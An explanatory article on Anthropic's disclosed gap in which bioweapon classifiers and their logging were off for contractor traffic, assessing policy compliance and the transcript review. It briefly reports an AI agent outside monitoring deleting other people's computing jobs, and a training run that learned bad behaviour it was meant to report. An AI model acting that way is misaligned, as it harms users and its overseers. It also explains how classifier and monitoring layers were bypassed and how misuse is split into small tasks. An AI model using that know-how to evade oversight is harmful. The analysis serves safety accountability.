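# Anthropic's 11 months without biological weapons classifiers on contractor traffic, and whether this broke its Responsible Scaling Policy

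## What had Anthropic promised about biological weapons, and what do the classifiers do?

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude family of AI models, disclosed an 11-month lapse in one of its main protections against biological weapons misuse. From May 2025 to April 2026 ("the gap"), the classifiers that stop Claude from helping with such weapons did not run on its conversations with human feedback contractors. Outside firms pay these contractors to talk to the models and rate their answers. There were roughly 50,000 contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The disclosure, made in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, raises the question of whether the company broke its published safety policy.

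The Responsible Scaling Policy is a set of rules that Anthropic wrote for itself in September 2023 to limit catastrophic risk from its models. Its core was a public commitment not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. When Anthropic announced a rewrite in February 2026, it called the policy "the voluntary framework we use to mitigate catastrophic risks" (Anthropic, 2026). According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, frameworks of this kind have since become a foundation for binding rules, including California's SB-53 and the EU AI Act.

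A voluntary policy can still be broken, and Anthropic has treated its Responsible Scaling Policy that way. On the web page where it logs changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) lists several ways it fell short of the exact requirements in the first year, including a round of evaluations that finished three days late.

### Thresholds and safeguards

Until February 2026, the policy set capability thresholds, levels of ability that would make a model markedly more dangerous, and specified in advance the safeguards a model would need if it reached them. These safeguards were grouped into increasingly strict AI Safety Level Standards, or ASLs. ASL-2 was the baseline for every Claude model until May 2025, and ASL-3 was the next level up. Each level included a Deployment Standard to address misuse by the model's users and a Security Standard to address theft of the model's weights, the numerical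 parameters that a thief could run without any safeguards.

The relevant weapons threshold is CBRN-3 (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defined it as the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. Anthropic was concerned that a model with this ability could greatly increase the number of people able to do this sort of damage, and saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve in step. A model at CBRN-3 needed both ASL-3 standards. A higher threshold, CBRN-4, covered substantial help to the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states.

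The procedure for deciding whether a model had reached a threshold began with a rough check of whether it was notably more capable than the last model Anthropic had tested in full. A fourfold rise in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms) counted, and so did six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and prompting. If the model met this standard, staff ran a comprehensive assessment, partly on versions without safety training, because a determined attacker might get past that training or steal the weights. Staff then had to make an affirmative case that the threshold was still sufficiently far away.

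If they made that case, ASL-2 remained enough. If they could not, Anthropic had to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold", upgrade to the ASL-3 safeguards, and check that the model did not need ASL-4. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member responsible for carrying out the policy, then judged whether the new safeguards met the standard. If the safeguards fell short, Anthropic had to find interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, or withdraw the model if it could not.

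In May 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model, with ASL-3 protections. It had not concluded that Opus 4 was past the CBRN-3 threshold, but it could no longer rule this out. A footnote in version 2.2 had anticipated a possibly long period in which Anthropic would choose to put the safeguards in place even though its models were not demonstrably close to a threshold. People often describe the activation as precautionary, which is accurate but can mislead, because version 2.2 called for the same upgrade whether a model had clearly passed the threshold or Anthropic could not rule it out.

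What the ASL-3 Deployment Standard asked for was a result. Anthropic had to show that its measures made it robust to persistent attempts at misuse, and seven criteria spelled out what such a showing involved, from layered defences to monitoring. The choice of tools was Anthropic's. Classifiers come from a separate document, a description of planned safeguards that Anthropic published in October 2024 and expressly called non-binding. It sketched four layers:

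- access controls, which fit the safeguards to the expected group of users
- classifiers that filter prompts and answers in real time
- slower monitoring after the fact
- a rapid response to newly found jailbreaks, the tricks that users devise to get around safeguards

Anthropic had therefore promised a defence that would hold up against determined misuse, and had said it planned to build that defence partly from classifiers. It had not explicitly promised a classifier on every conversation, and much of the argument over the gap is about how much that difference matters.

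### Which version applied when

During the gap, on 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of the policy with version 3.0, which it describes as a comprehensive rewrite. The new version introduced roadmaps with safety goals and Risk Reports, which are periodic public assessments of the risk from all the company's deployed models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) covers the ASLs, once central to the policy, in an appendix. Four smaller revisions followed within five months, most recently Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appears in the table, is a body outside Anthropic's management with a consulting and oversight role.

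| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 May 2025 | Version 2.2 takes effect. Its only change is to a footnote on insider threats in the Security Standard |
| Later in May 2025 | Anthropic activates ASL-3 protections with Claude Opus 4. The gap begins |
| 24 February 2026 | Version 3.0 takes effect |
| 2 April 2026 | Version 3.1 clarifies the threshold for automated AI research |
| April 2026 | Anthropic discovers the gap and closes it |
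| 29 April 2026 | Version 3.2 lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside review of Risk Reports |
| 26 May 2026 | Version 3.3 revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 8 July 2026 | Version 3.4 takes effect |
| 14 August 2026 | Anthropic discloses the gap |

About nine of the 11 months fell under version 2.2 and its if-then rule. The remaining five to nine weeks, from 24 February to some point in April, fell mostly under version 3.0. Versions 3.3 and 3.4 came too late to apply to the gap, though 3.4 was in force when Anthropic reported it.

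Anthropic changed its labels along with its rules, and its 2026 documents use CB-1 for the threat of non-novel chemical and biological weapons, meaning kinds that already exist. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi (2026), explains that Anthropic separates these from novel weapons because it presumes that well-resourced groups could already make existing weapons without AI, so the danger from those weapons comes from people with fewer resources. AI might help even well-resourced groups make novel weapons.

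CB-1 therefore covers much the same people as CBRN-3 did, but without the radiological and nuclear weapons. It can reasonably be read as the successor to the chemical and biological part of CBRN-3, though this is an inference from the two descriptions. The match is imperfect because CBRN-3 was a level of model ability that triggered a fixed set of safeguards, while CB-1 is a threat. The May 2026 revision concerned the other category, novel weapons. The Next Web reports that the test for that category changed from whether AI can "significantly help" an attacker to whether it can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The gap in classifier coverage bears most directly on the non-novel category. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the disclosure, connects the gap to a worse rating that Anthropic gave that category in retrospect.

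### How a blocking classifier works

A blocking classifier is a second, smaller AI model that runs alongside the main one and whose only job is to recognise content that could help someone make a biological weapon. If a user asks Claude how to grow a dangerous pathogen, one classifier checks the question as it arrives. If the question passes, another classifier scores Claude's answer as it is written, updating the score with each token (a word or part of a word). If the score passes a set threshold, the system cuts the answer off, which can happen mid-sentence, before the useful part reaches the user. The system also logs the classifier's flag so that reviewers can examine the case later.

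Anthropic builds these classifiers from a written set of rules, which it calls a constitution, that sorts biological topics into permitted and blocked. Staff produce training examples from the rules and train the classifier on them. Borderline cases are the hardest part, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples from ordinary medicine. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on the toxic components of snake venom. A request from a weapons maker can look just like a request from either kind of researcher. Anthropic therefore sets the classifier to err toward blocking, so it also blocks some questions that are very probably harmless.

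Claude's own refusals, by contrast, come from training the main model to decline harmful requests. If a user finds a phrasing that gets past this training, a separate classifier means the same phrasing must also get past a second model that was trained differently. With the classifier switched off, Claude is still trained to refuse, but there is no second check when that training fails.

Later review can be slower and more thorough because nobody is waiting for a reply. In the October 2024 plan, a cheap model would scan the traffic and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one. Later review can expose an attacker who spreads a project over weeks of innocent-looking questions, and it can lead to a ban, but it cannot take back an answer the user has already read. It also needs records to work from. During the gap, the setting that switched off blocking for contractors also switched off the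 logging of flags, so one fault disabled two of the layers.

These safeguards protect only the traffic that passes through the classifiers. Tests of the classifiers' strength are mostly jailbreak attempts, which try to get a harmful request past a classifier that is running. Thezvi remarks that if someone claimed to have beaten Anthropic's classifiers, he would think there was a good chance that they had gone around them instead. The gap let contractor traffic go around the classifiers, and no jailbreak test on the public product would have revealed it.

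Anthropic relies on the classifiers more now than it did in May 2025. It had doubts about Opus 4, but its finding about Claude Fable 5, which it released to the public in 2026, is firmer. Its assessments show that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant uplift, meaning ability that the person could not get elsewhere. Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers by invitation only, and differs from it in having broader classifier coverage. At launch the classifiers blocked almost every biology question. When a classifier fires, the system hands the request to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology.

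On 7 August 2026, a week before it disclosed the gap, Anthropic announced a retrained classifier that cut these handovers by about 85% in its own testing. Most questions about health and classroom biology no longer trigger the switch to Opus 5, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still do.

### Why contractors talk to the models

After its first round of training, a language model can continue a piece of text, but it does not reliably answer questions well. To improve it, developers collect human feedback. Most commonly, a contractor writes a prompt, reads two answers and marks the better one. The developer uses many thousands of these choices to train a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer, and then trains the main model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Other contractors write test questions or grade long conversations.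 Some do red-teaming, which means trying, with permission, to make the model produce something harmful so that the developer can fix the weakness.

Little of this is possible without a working model. The Next Web reports that the vast majority of Anthropic's contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the model, rather than only rate a fixed set of answers. In practice, they could ask questions about as freely as a paying customer can. Red-teamers have a reason to work with lighter safeguards, since they learn little about Claude's own refusals if a classifier blocks the exchange first. It is harder to see why a contractor who compares answers about cooking or tax law would need the biology classifiers off.

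Version 2.2 described deployment safeguards as covering external users (users and customers) and internal users (employees). A contractor who works for an outside vendor doesn't clearly fit either category. The October 2024 plan allowed adjusted safeguards for partners who needed them, provided Anthropic first vetted their trustworthiness and the purpose of their work to make up for the missing protection. But for the human feedback contractors, the vendors did the vetting.

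## How did contractor traffic run without the classifiers for 11 months?

Human feedback contractors fit neither of the policy's two groups, external users and employees, but Anthropic's software treated their conversations as internal use. A request to Claude can carry a flag, a label that determines how the system processes it. One flag, meant only for internal use, switched off the blocking classifiers, and thezvi reports that the contractors' traffic carried it. The fault affected all traffic on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where the contractors work.

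Anthropic had ordinary reasons for wanting such a flag. Its staff have to measure what a model could do for a weapons maker if the safeguards failed, and they can't do that while a classifier cuts off the answers. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* also considers the risk from AI agents that are exempt from the classifiers, so running a model without them was not unusual in itself. The Next Web and thezvi say the flag was for internal use, while an engineering commentary, *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), says it was for internal testing, which is narrower. Conversations with tens of thousands of people at outside firms fit neither purpose well.

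It is not clear from these accounts how the flag came to be on contractor traffic. One guess is that someone set it for the whole platform with staff in mind, so contractors got the staff exemption without anyone deciding to give it to them. When Anthropic later searched the transcripts, many of the conversations it picked out came from its own teams, who were working on the same infrastructure as the contractors. A platform-wide setting would also fit the fact that the fault covered all the traffic, because a mistake in setting up one vendor or project would have covered only part of it.

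### Why the fault stayed hidden

The same flag also stopped the system from recording what the classifiers caught, which made the fault very hard to see. Anthropic said flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms", as quoted by The Next Web.

When a working classifier blocks an answer, the user sees it stop and the company's records show an alert. The flag turned off both the blocking and the recording, so there was no mismatch between them to notice. If it had turned off only the blocking, red-teamers on the platforms would have kept setting off alerts, and a reviewer who opened one would have found a complete answer instead of a blocked one. If it had turned off only the recording, red-teamers would have kept running into blocked answers, and eventually somebody would probably have asked why the records didn't show them.

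With both off, contractors had nothing to complain about, because a conversation with no classifier looks the same as one in which the classifier found nothing wrong. Reviewers received no alerts from the platforms, but they would also have received none if nobody had asked about a pathogen.

The gap was harder to notice because it began in May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these classifiers. The classifiers had never worked on contractor traffic, so the number of alerts from it stayed at zero from the first day. If they had worked for a few months and then stopped, staff or an automatic check could have noticed the fall in alerts.

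*Anthropic's AI Risk Report* treats the use of one switch for both blocking and recording as the central design error. It argues that recording should continue when someone turns off blocking, whether for a test or in an emergency. Anthropic may have joined the two to spare reviewers, since staff who test dangerous questions all day would flood the review queue with meaningless alerts. But it could have kept the records and avoided the flood by marking those alerts as internal and filtering them out of the queue.

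thezvi sees a problem both in the mistake itself and in how often such mistakes last a long time and apply at enormous scale before anyone catches them.

### The scale of the access

Anthropic continually uses human feedback to build its models, and Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* lists human annotation as one of the company's sources of training data. A setting that covered all of this human feedback work applied to about 133 million exchanges over the 11 months, or close to 400,000 a day.

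That comes to about 2,700 exchanges for each of roughly 50,000 people, or eight a day if everyone had worked for the whole period. Many contractors probably came and went, so those active on a given day would have averaged more. A handful of heavy users could have sent many times that number.

*Anthropic's AI Risk Report* refers to 133 million conversations, but The Next Web and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* both refer to exchanges. An exchange most naturally means one message and its reply, and a single conversation can contain dozens. If that is the meaning here, the number of separate conversations was much smaller than 133 million, though still very large.

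What one person could do on the platform matters more here than the total. Most contractors had open-ended access, so they could pick a topic, ask a follow-up question, describe a failed experiment and ask what went wrong, or rephrase a request that Claude had just refused. The classifiers exist to interrupt these kinds of exchange.

The public accounts do not list the models involved. Anthropic introduced the classifiers with Claude Opus 4, so the gap concerns that model and the later ones that were supposed to have the same protection. It may also concern versions that the public never used, because developers collect much of their human feedback while a model is still in training. If contractors were talking to unfinished models, the rest of those models' safety training could have been unfinished too.

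### Who checked the contractors

Anthropic lets some outsiders use its models without these classifiers. Anthropic says its staff vet these users manually, checking whether the organisation is legitimate, whether it complies with company policies and how well it protects its information. A university laboratory that works on vaccines, for example, would have to pass this vetting before it could ask Claude about virology without interruption.

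The contractors received much the same exemption without such a check by Anthropic. Vendors were responsible for vetting them, and many of these vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors", according to Anthropic's document as quoted by The Next Web. The people of concern under CB-1 have modest resources, which makes them easier to screen out than state agents, who might have a false identity and a convincing work history. Other vendors may have screened more strictly, but an attacker would have needed only one weak vendor.

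A footnote in the same document acknowledges that before April 2026 a threat actor could probably have got a job with one of the vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. This is an estimate of how hard it would have been to get in, and does not mean that anyone did.

Red-teaming was the obvious role for such a person to seek. A red-teamer assigned to biology is supposed to draw out dangerous answers, so detailed questions about toxins would not have looked unusual. Most other contractors who asked them would have stood out from colleagues working on spreadsheets or essays. A background in microbiology might even have helped the application, though it ought to interest a security screener.

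This makes it less reassuring that the affected people were contractors and not the general public. The fifty thousand contractors were a far smaller group than Claude's customers, and each had gone through some kind of hiring. But the hiring was not designed to keep out the people the classifiers were meant to stop, and it offered a determined applicant access without those classifiers, which no customer could get just by signing up.

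### What protection remained

The first remaining barrier was Claude's training to refuse. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that Anthropic had removed it for contractors in general, and most of them had no need for a model without it. Its strength would have depended on the model and, if contractors used unfinished versions, on the stage of training. Anthropic's document, in a passage quoted by thezvi, describes an early version of the model behind Claude Fable 5 that, because of a bug in one dataset, learned to engage in bad behaviour it was supposed to learn to report. When testers wrote the opening of a harmful answer for it, it complied about twice as often as an earlier model had at a comparable stage. Anthropic restarted the training from a point before the error. There is no sign that contractors used that version, but it shows why a released model's refusals are an uncertain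 guide to those of a model in development.

Some contractors on these platforms were paid to try to get past the model's refusals, and they could learn from each failed attempt. With no classifier behind the refusals, they needed to find only one phrasing that the model would answer.

The second protection was that Anthropic had kept transcripts of the conversations, even though it had no alerts to go with them. It could therefore search the traffic later for signs of misuse. Anthropic was lucky to have these records. In another failure described in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, an AI agent outside the company's monitoring deleted a large number of other people's computing jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

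Stored transcripts are still a weak substitute for a classifier, since nobody looks through 133 million exchanges without a reason to. Anthropic had no alert to prompt a search until April 2026.

Contractors were also less anonymous than an ordinary customer who signs up with an email address and a payment card. A vendor had hired them and was paying them, so an investigator would have had a name to start from. That might have discouraged some people, but it would have done little to deter someone who had taken the job under a false name or did not expect an investigation.

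### Discovery and repair

Anthropic discovered the gap in April 2026 and began running the classifiers on contractor traffic the same month. The public accounts don't include what prompted the discovery. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* says that engineers usually find faults of this sort while investigating something else, and it gives a clear example. Filters that should have kept a set of harmful example conversations out of the training data had been misconfigured for several generations of models, and staff found out only when they looked into a recent model's odd behaviour. This pattern across incidents is not evidence of how Anthropic found the gap in contractor traffic.

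Few details of the repair are available either. At a minimum, the fix must have stopped the flag from exempting contractor traffic. A more thorough fix would also have separated recording from blocking, so that any future mistaken exemption would show up in the records. A repeat is more likely if Anthropic didn't do this, because removing the flag from one platform doesn't stop someone from attaching it elsewhere.

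The footnote about hiring limits its warning to the period before April 2026. This may mean that the vendors' screening or the limits on contractors' access also became stricter that month. It could equally mean only that getting hired was no longer a way around the classifiers once they were running.

### The separate incident with an API key

Also in April 2026, someone outside Anthropic told the company about a different problem on the same platforms. A few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get an API key, a credential that lets software send requests directly to a model. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work, including Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. The company was holding that model back from general release, largely because of its skill at cyberattacks.

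The route was open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview without blocking classifiers for biology. The missing classifiers may have had the same cause as the gap, since the platforms were the same, but the two most detailed accounts of the incident do not make that connection. Anthropic responded quickly once it received a tip, containing the access within 90 minutes and closing the route the same day, but by then the exposure had lasted for weeks.

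According to The Next Web's account of Anthropic's document, nobody took model weights, reached customer data or broke into the company's core networks. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* adds that the contractors' access ran through a vendor's environment, not the production API that customers' software uses. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk to be low, and thezvi agrees with that judgement on biological weapons. He would worry most about distillation, in which someone collects a strong model's answers in bulk and uses them to train another model. That model might then have some of the same dangerous abilities without the safeguards.

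This incident was separate from the 11-month gap, though both came to light in the same month and involved contractors and missing classifiers. During the gap, contractors who did exactly what their vendors asked were talking to Claude without the classifiers. The API-key incident was far smaller and lasted weeks, but it involved a few people who broke the rules, and it exposed Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had not intended them to use at all. It would therefore be wrong to say that 50,000 contractors had unfiltered access to Mythos Preview for 11 months.

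A third account from that month may or may not describe the same events. On 21 April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a small group had been using Mythos Preview without permission since the day Anthropic announced it. The group met in a private Discord channel and, according to The Next Web's summary of the report, apparently found the model by guessing its web address. The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration as proof. Fortune (2026) added that the group got in partly because one member was a third-party contractor. Anthropic said then that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments".

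The model, the month and the route through a vendor all match the API-key incident. The method sounds different, because one account involves guessing an address and the other obtaining a key, though an intruder could well need both. Bloomberg and Anthropic may have been describing the same event, but none of these sources says so. Even if they were, the Discord group's regular use of Mythos Preview would be evidence only about a few people who went looking for a restricted model, not about what the other contractors did during the gap.

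## Did anyone use the gap to seek help with a weapon?

For the great majority of contractors, the only direct evidence is in the transcripts that Anthropic had kept. After Anthropic found the gap, it had its model Claude Sonnet 5 search every message that people had sent on the platforms in those 11 months for harmful biological content. The Next Web reports that Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, about one for every 111,000 exchanges. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the other 440 came from deliberate red-teaming.

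Staff then read the 62, plus a random 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use, meaning the same information could serve ordinary research or a weapon. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk.

The review is good evidence against open, widespread misuse. If dozens of contractors hired to compare essays had plainly asked for help with a weapon, Sonnet 5 would almost certainly have flagged some of them, and staff would have seen those among the 62. The review was much less likely to catch a single careful person.

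Sonnet 5 also ranks below Anthropic's Opus and Mythos classes, according to its system card, the document of test results that accompanies each release. Anthropic may have picked it because a smaller model is cheaper to run over so much traffic. It should easily spot a blunt request, but a run of specialised questions from someone who knows biology would be harder to spot. The Next Web describes the scan as covering the human turns, which are the contractors' side of each conversation. If the scan left out Claude's replies, Sonnet 5 could assess what people asked for but not what they got.

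### How much a clean result can rule out

Suppose n people sought help with a weapon during the gap, and the review had a probability r of catching each of them, independently of the others. The review could catch someone only if Sonnet 5 flagged the transcript and a member of staff read it and recognised what it was. The chance of missing one person is 1 − r, so the chance of missing all n is (1 − r)ⁿ. By the usual convention, n is consistent with the review catching no one if that chance is at least 5%.

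| Chance of catching each case (r) | Most cases that fit with finding none | Chance of missing them all |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 10.0% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 6.3% |
| 0.2 | 13 | 5.5% |

These values of r are illustrations, since The Next Web's account gives no accuracy figure for the scan. Anthropic could estimate one. It should be able to identify from its records the exercises in which red-teamers were told to elicit dangerous biology, and could then count how many of those transcripts Sonnet 5 flagged. It could also add invented conversations to the archive, some blunt and some carefully disguised, and count how many the scan flagged.

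The assumption of independence overstates the review's chance of finding anything if Sonnet 5 tends to miss a certain style of question, because it would then tend to miss everyone who uses that style.

The figures in the middle column are only upper limits, and the true number may well be zero. thezvi points out that very few people want to make these weapons even in theory, and that those who do face many other barriers. An outsider had no obvious reason to seek work with a vendor for this purpose, because even Anthropic didn't know the classifiers were off there. Someone already on the platform could have found out by accident, if Claude answered a question at work that the public version had blocked.

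### The red-teaming transcripts

r was much lower for red-teamers than for other contractors. Staff read only 30 of the 378 flagged transcripts from red-teaming, or about 8%. If Sonnet 5 flagged half of the real cases in this group, r would be about 0.04, and finding none would be consistent with as many as 73 real cases.

Anthropic had a sensible reason for setting most of these transcripts aside, since asking dangerous questions is a red-teamer's job. But a threat actor who got in as a red-teamer would have left transcripts with the same label as an honest red-teamer's. Setting them aside therefore excluded most of the work done in a role that Anthropic considers a likely way in for threat actors.

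The random sample only partly makes up for this. At the same 5% level, 30 clean transcripts out of 378 are still consistent with up to 34 bad ones among the 348 that staff did not read, or about a tenth. Reading all 378 would have been little work compared with scanning the whole archive.

Even a full reading might not settle the matter, because an honest red-teamer and a dishonest one can type the same words. A reviewer would have to compare each person's questions with their assignment. Red-teamers have usually made their point once Claude gives a harmful answer, so someone who kept asking for practical detail, or returned to the topic after the exercise ended, would deserve a closer look.

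### Whether short conversations are reassuring

Anthropic is confident partly because most of the conversations were short. The reasoning appears in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which explains that Anthropic mainly studies whether a model can help someone through long, failure-prone processes with "many bottleneck steps", rather than whether it can answer a single question (Anthropic, 2026). A person attempting such a process would need help repeatedly. According to thezvi, Anthropic also argues that the models' poor strategic judgment makes it unlikely that anyone could get much from one interaction.

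thezvi agrees that sustained help is more dangerous, but he thinks a single conversation could still matter a great deal. An attacker might be stuck on only one or two steps, and one answer could be enough to get past them. Poor strategic judgment in the model would not trouble somebody who already has a plan and lacks a particular piece of knowledge.

His objection is strongest for people with real training. A complete novice would need weeks of help with nearly every step, which should leave long transcripts. The people of concern under CB-1 fall somewhere in between.

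The strength of this argument also depends on which conversations Anthropic means, which The Next Web's summary leaves unclear. If it means all the traffic on the platforms, the argument is weak, because the typical length of millions of conversations doesn't show how one unusual user behaved. If it means the conversations that Sonnet 5 flagged, or the handful that staff judged potentially dual-use, the argument is considerably stronger.

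A short conversation can also be part of a long project. Anthropic's September 2026 report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* describes groups developing conventional weapons who split their work over many sessions to hide its purpose. It also describes a user who was building malware. Claude refused nine out of ten of his openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when he broke the work into small tasks. To spot a contractor splitting up work this way, a reviewer would have to read that person's conversations together.

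### How much the models could have helped

The closest evidence on what a contractor could have gained comes from a trial that happened to take place during the gap. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Between June and August 2025, the participants worked alone in a laboratory on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. The models, which included Claude Opus 4, ran without safety classifiers, so the AI group had much the same kind of access as Anthropic's contractors that summer.

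Only four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks. The AI group did somewhat better at most individual tasks. For example, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

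This is mildly reassuring about the first months of the gap, but the trial was too small to exclude a substantial effect. So few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating the result as a worst case. Their participants had four hours of training in using AI, whereas a red-teamer spends working days getting answers out of a model. But the trial also supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, which an attacker would have to find.

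Models seem to help much more with work at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity and found that those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that a more skilled user could have got more out of them. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. That makes Claude's own refusals during the gap look like weaker protection, but it also suggests that a contractor could have found some of the same help elsewhere.

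*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a 2026 review of the field, combines the two results in much the same way. It adds that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. A red-teamer hired for a background in microbiology would fit that description.

thezvi is not very worried by an improvement of 1.4 times, since AI will speed up nearly all intellectual work. He worries about something more like a tenfold gain, and above all about people becoming able to do things that were previously out of their reach.

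The models also improved during the gap. Anthropic says its tests of 2025 models such as Opus 4 clearly showed that they were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. It no longer says this of its recent models. By April 2026 it judged that Mythos Preview could give specific, actionable information relevant to CB-1 and might save even experts substantial time, though no participant using the model in its trials produced a plan without critical shortcomings. A contractor with access to the newest models in the last months of the gap could therefore have got considerably more help than the people in the laboratory trial did.

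Later tests had similar results. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 describes a test in which five teams, each with a biologist, an operations expert and a skilled AI user, planned catastrophic scenarios with the model. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most steps, though again every plan had critical gaps. In a chemical trial, seven chemists with the model outperformed three with only the internet. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, and in September it reached the same judgement about Mythos 5.1. Both models came out after the gap had closed, so they are relevant to it only as a sign of how fast the risk was growing.

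The groups in these trials are very small. In an outside review of the Mythos 5.1 finding, MCNAIR urges Anthropic to run more tests with human participants and to conduct independent risk assessments. Other developers have the same problem. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) includes a trial of whether a new model helps a novice plan a biological attack more than an existing one does, and the result was not statistically significant.

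### What suspicious use looks like

The five biological cases in Anthropic's September misuse report arose on customer accounts and reseller services. All of them involved working scientists who had got around Anthropic's regional restrictions, and several had hidden the purpose of their work. Anthropic does not assert that any of them intended harm. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told The New York Times that nobody announces a plan to build a weapon "in a comic book kind of way", according to Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*.

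Anthropic observes that users who openly state harmful intent are often unsophisticated, while more capable ones ask questions that look like ordinary research. Sonnet 5's scan of contractor traffic would therefore have worked best on unsophisticated users. This counts in the review's favour, because many of the people of concern under CB-1 probably fit that description, but the scan would have been less likely to catch a trained biologist in a red-teaming job.

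In one of the five cases, a researcher outside the United States sent thousands of messages over several weeks to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block that kind of work, so the researcher used only two of its weakest models, and Anthropic estimates that the help was mostly clerical. Contractors who used the stronger models during the gap faced no such block.

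In another case, a reseller's customer had Claude Opus 5 draft a grant application for research on a family of dangerous viruses in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and experimental design. The classifiers allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. The customer got substantial scientific help from a short conversation, though nothing in the case shows that anyone was making a weapon.

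Anthropic also looked at 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found roughly 35 research efforts, most ordinary civilian science and some with notable dual-use potential. It presents its findings as evidence of serious dual-use research by people who routinely evade its controls, "not of the imminence of biological threats". These users could already reach Claude through resellers, so they had little need to take a job rating its answers. The contractor platforms would have been more useful to someone without such connections who wanted a strong model with no classifier.

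A grant application about a mosquito-borne virus prompted a wider investigation because it named civilian researchers but the work was to take place at a military institute. Anthropic could not judge how worried to be from the text alone. The handful of dual-use conversations from the gap need to be checked against their context in the same way. Anthropic could ask the vendors which contractors wrote them, what those contractors had been assigned to do, and whether the questions fitted the work.

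## Did the gap break the version of the policy in force until February 2026?

The search of the transcripts was mostly reassuring, but Anthropic could have broken its policy even if no one was harmed. Version 2.2 of the policy was in force for about nine of the 11 months. Its rules against misuse, called the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, are in section 4.1.

"Broke" could mean three things. Anthropic may have failed to meet a written requirement, whether or not anyone knew it. It may have approved Claude Opus 4 for release because of a false belief about its safeguards. Or someone in charge may have known that the classifiers were off and ignored the rule. There is far less evidence of a knowing violation than of a missed requirement, though it would be much more serious.

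Few commentators have addressed the question. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* calls the gap "not a minor incident regardless of outcome" but does not say whether it broke the policy. thezvi, writing about safety frameworks in general, says he takes them seriously but no longer literally, because he expects a company to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He would still like companies to honour the wording, "because that is what commitments are for", even when they think a case shouldn't count.

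### Whether the standard covered contractors

Version 2.2 required Anthropic to upgrade to ASL-3 whenever it could not rule out that a model needed the added protection, and Anthropic gave this as its reason for activating ASL-3 for Opus 4. This counts against the argument that Anthropic used the classifiers voluntarily and so could not break the policy by leaving them off. That argument relies on the standard applying only to models that needed ASL-3 protection, and Anthropic was openly unsure whether Opus 4 did. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) leaves open a return to ASL-2 if the older protections turned out to be enough.

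The argument does work for Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model of the same generation. Anthropic found that Sonnet 4 did not approach the threshold, so the standard did not cover contractors who talked to it without classifiers. Some of the 133 million exchanges may have been with Sonnet 4.

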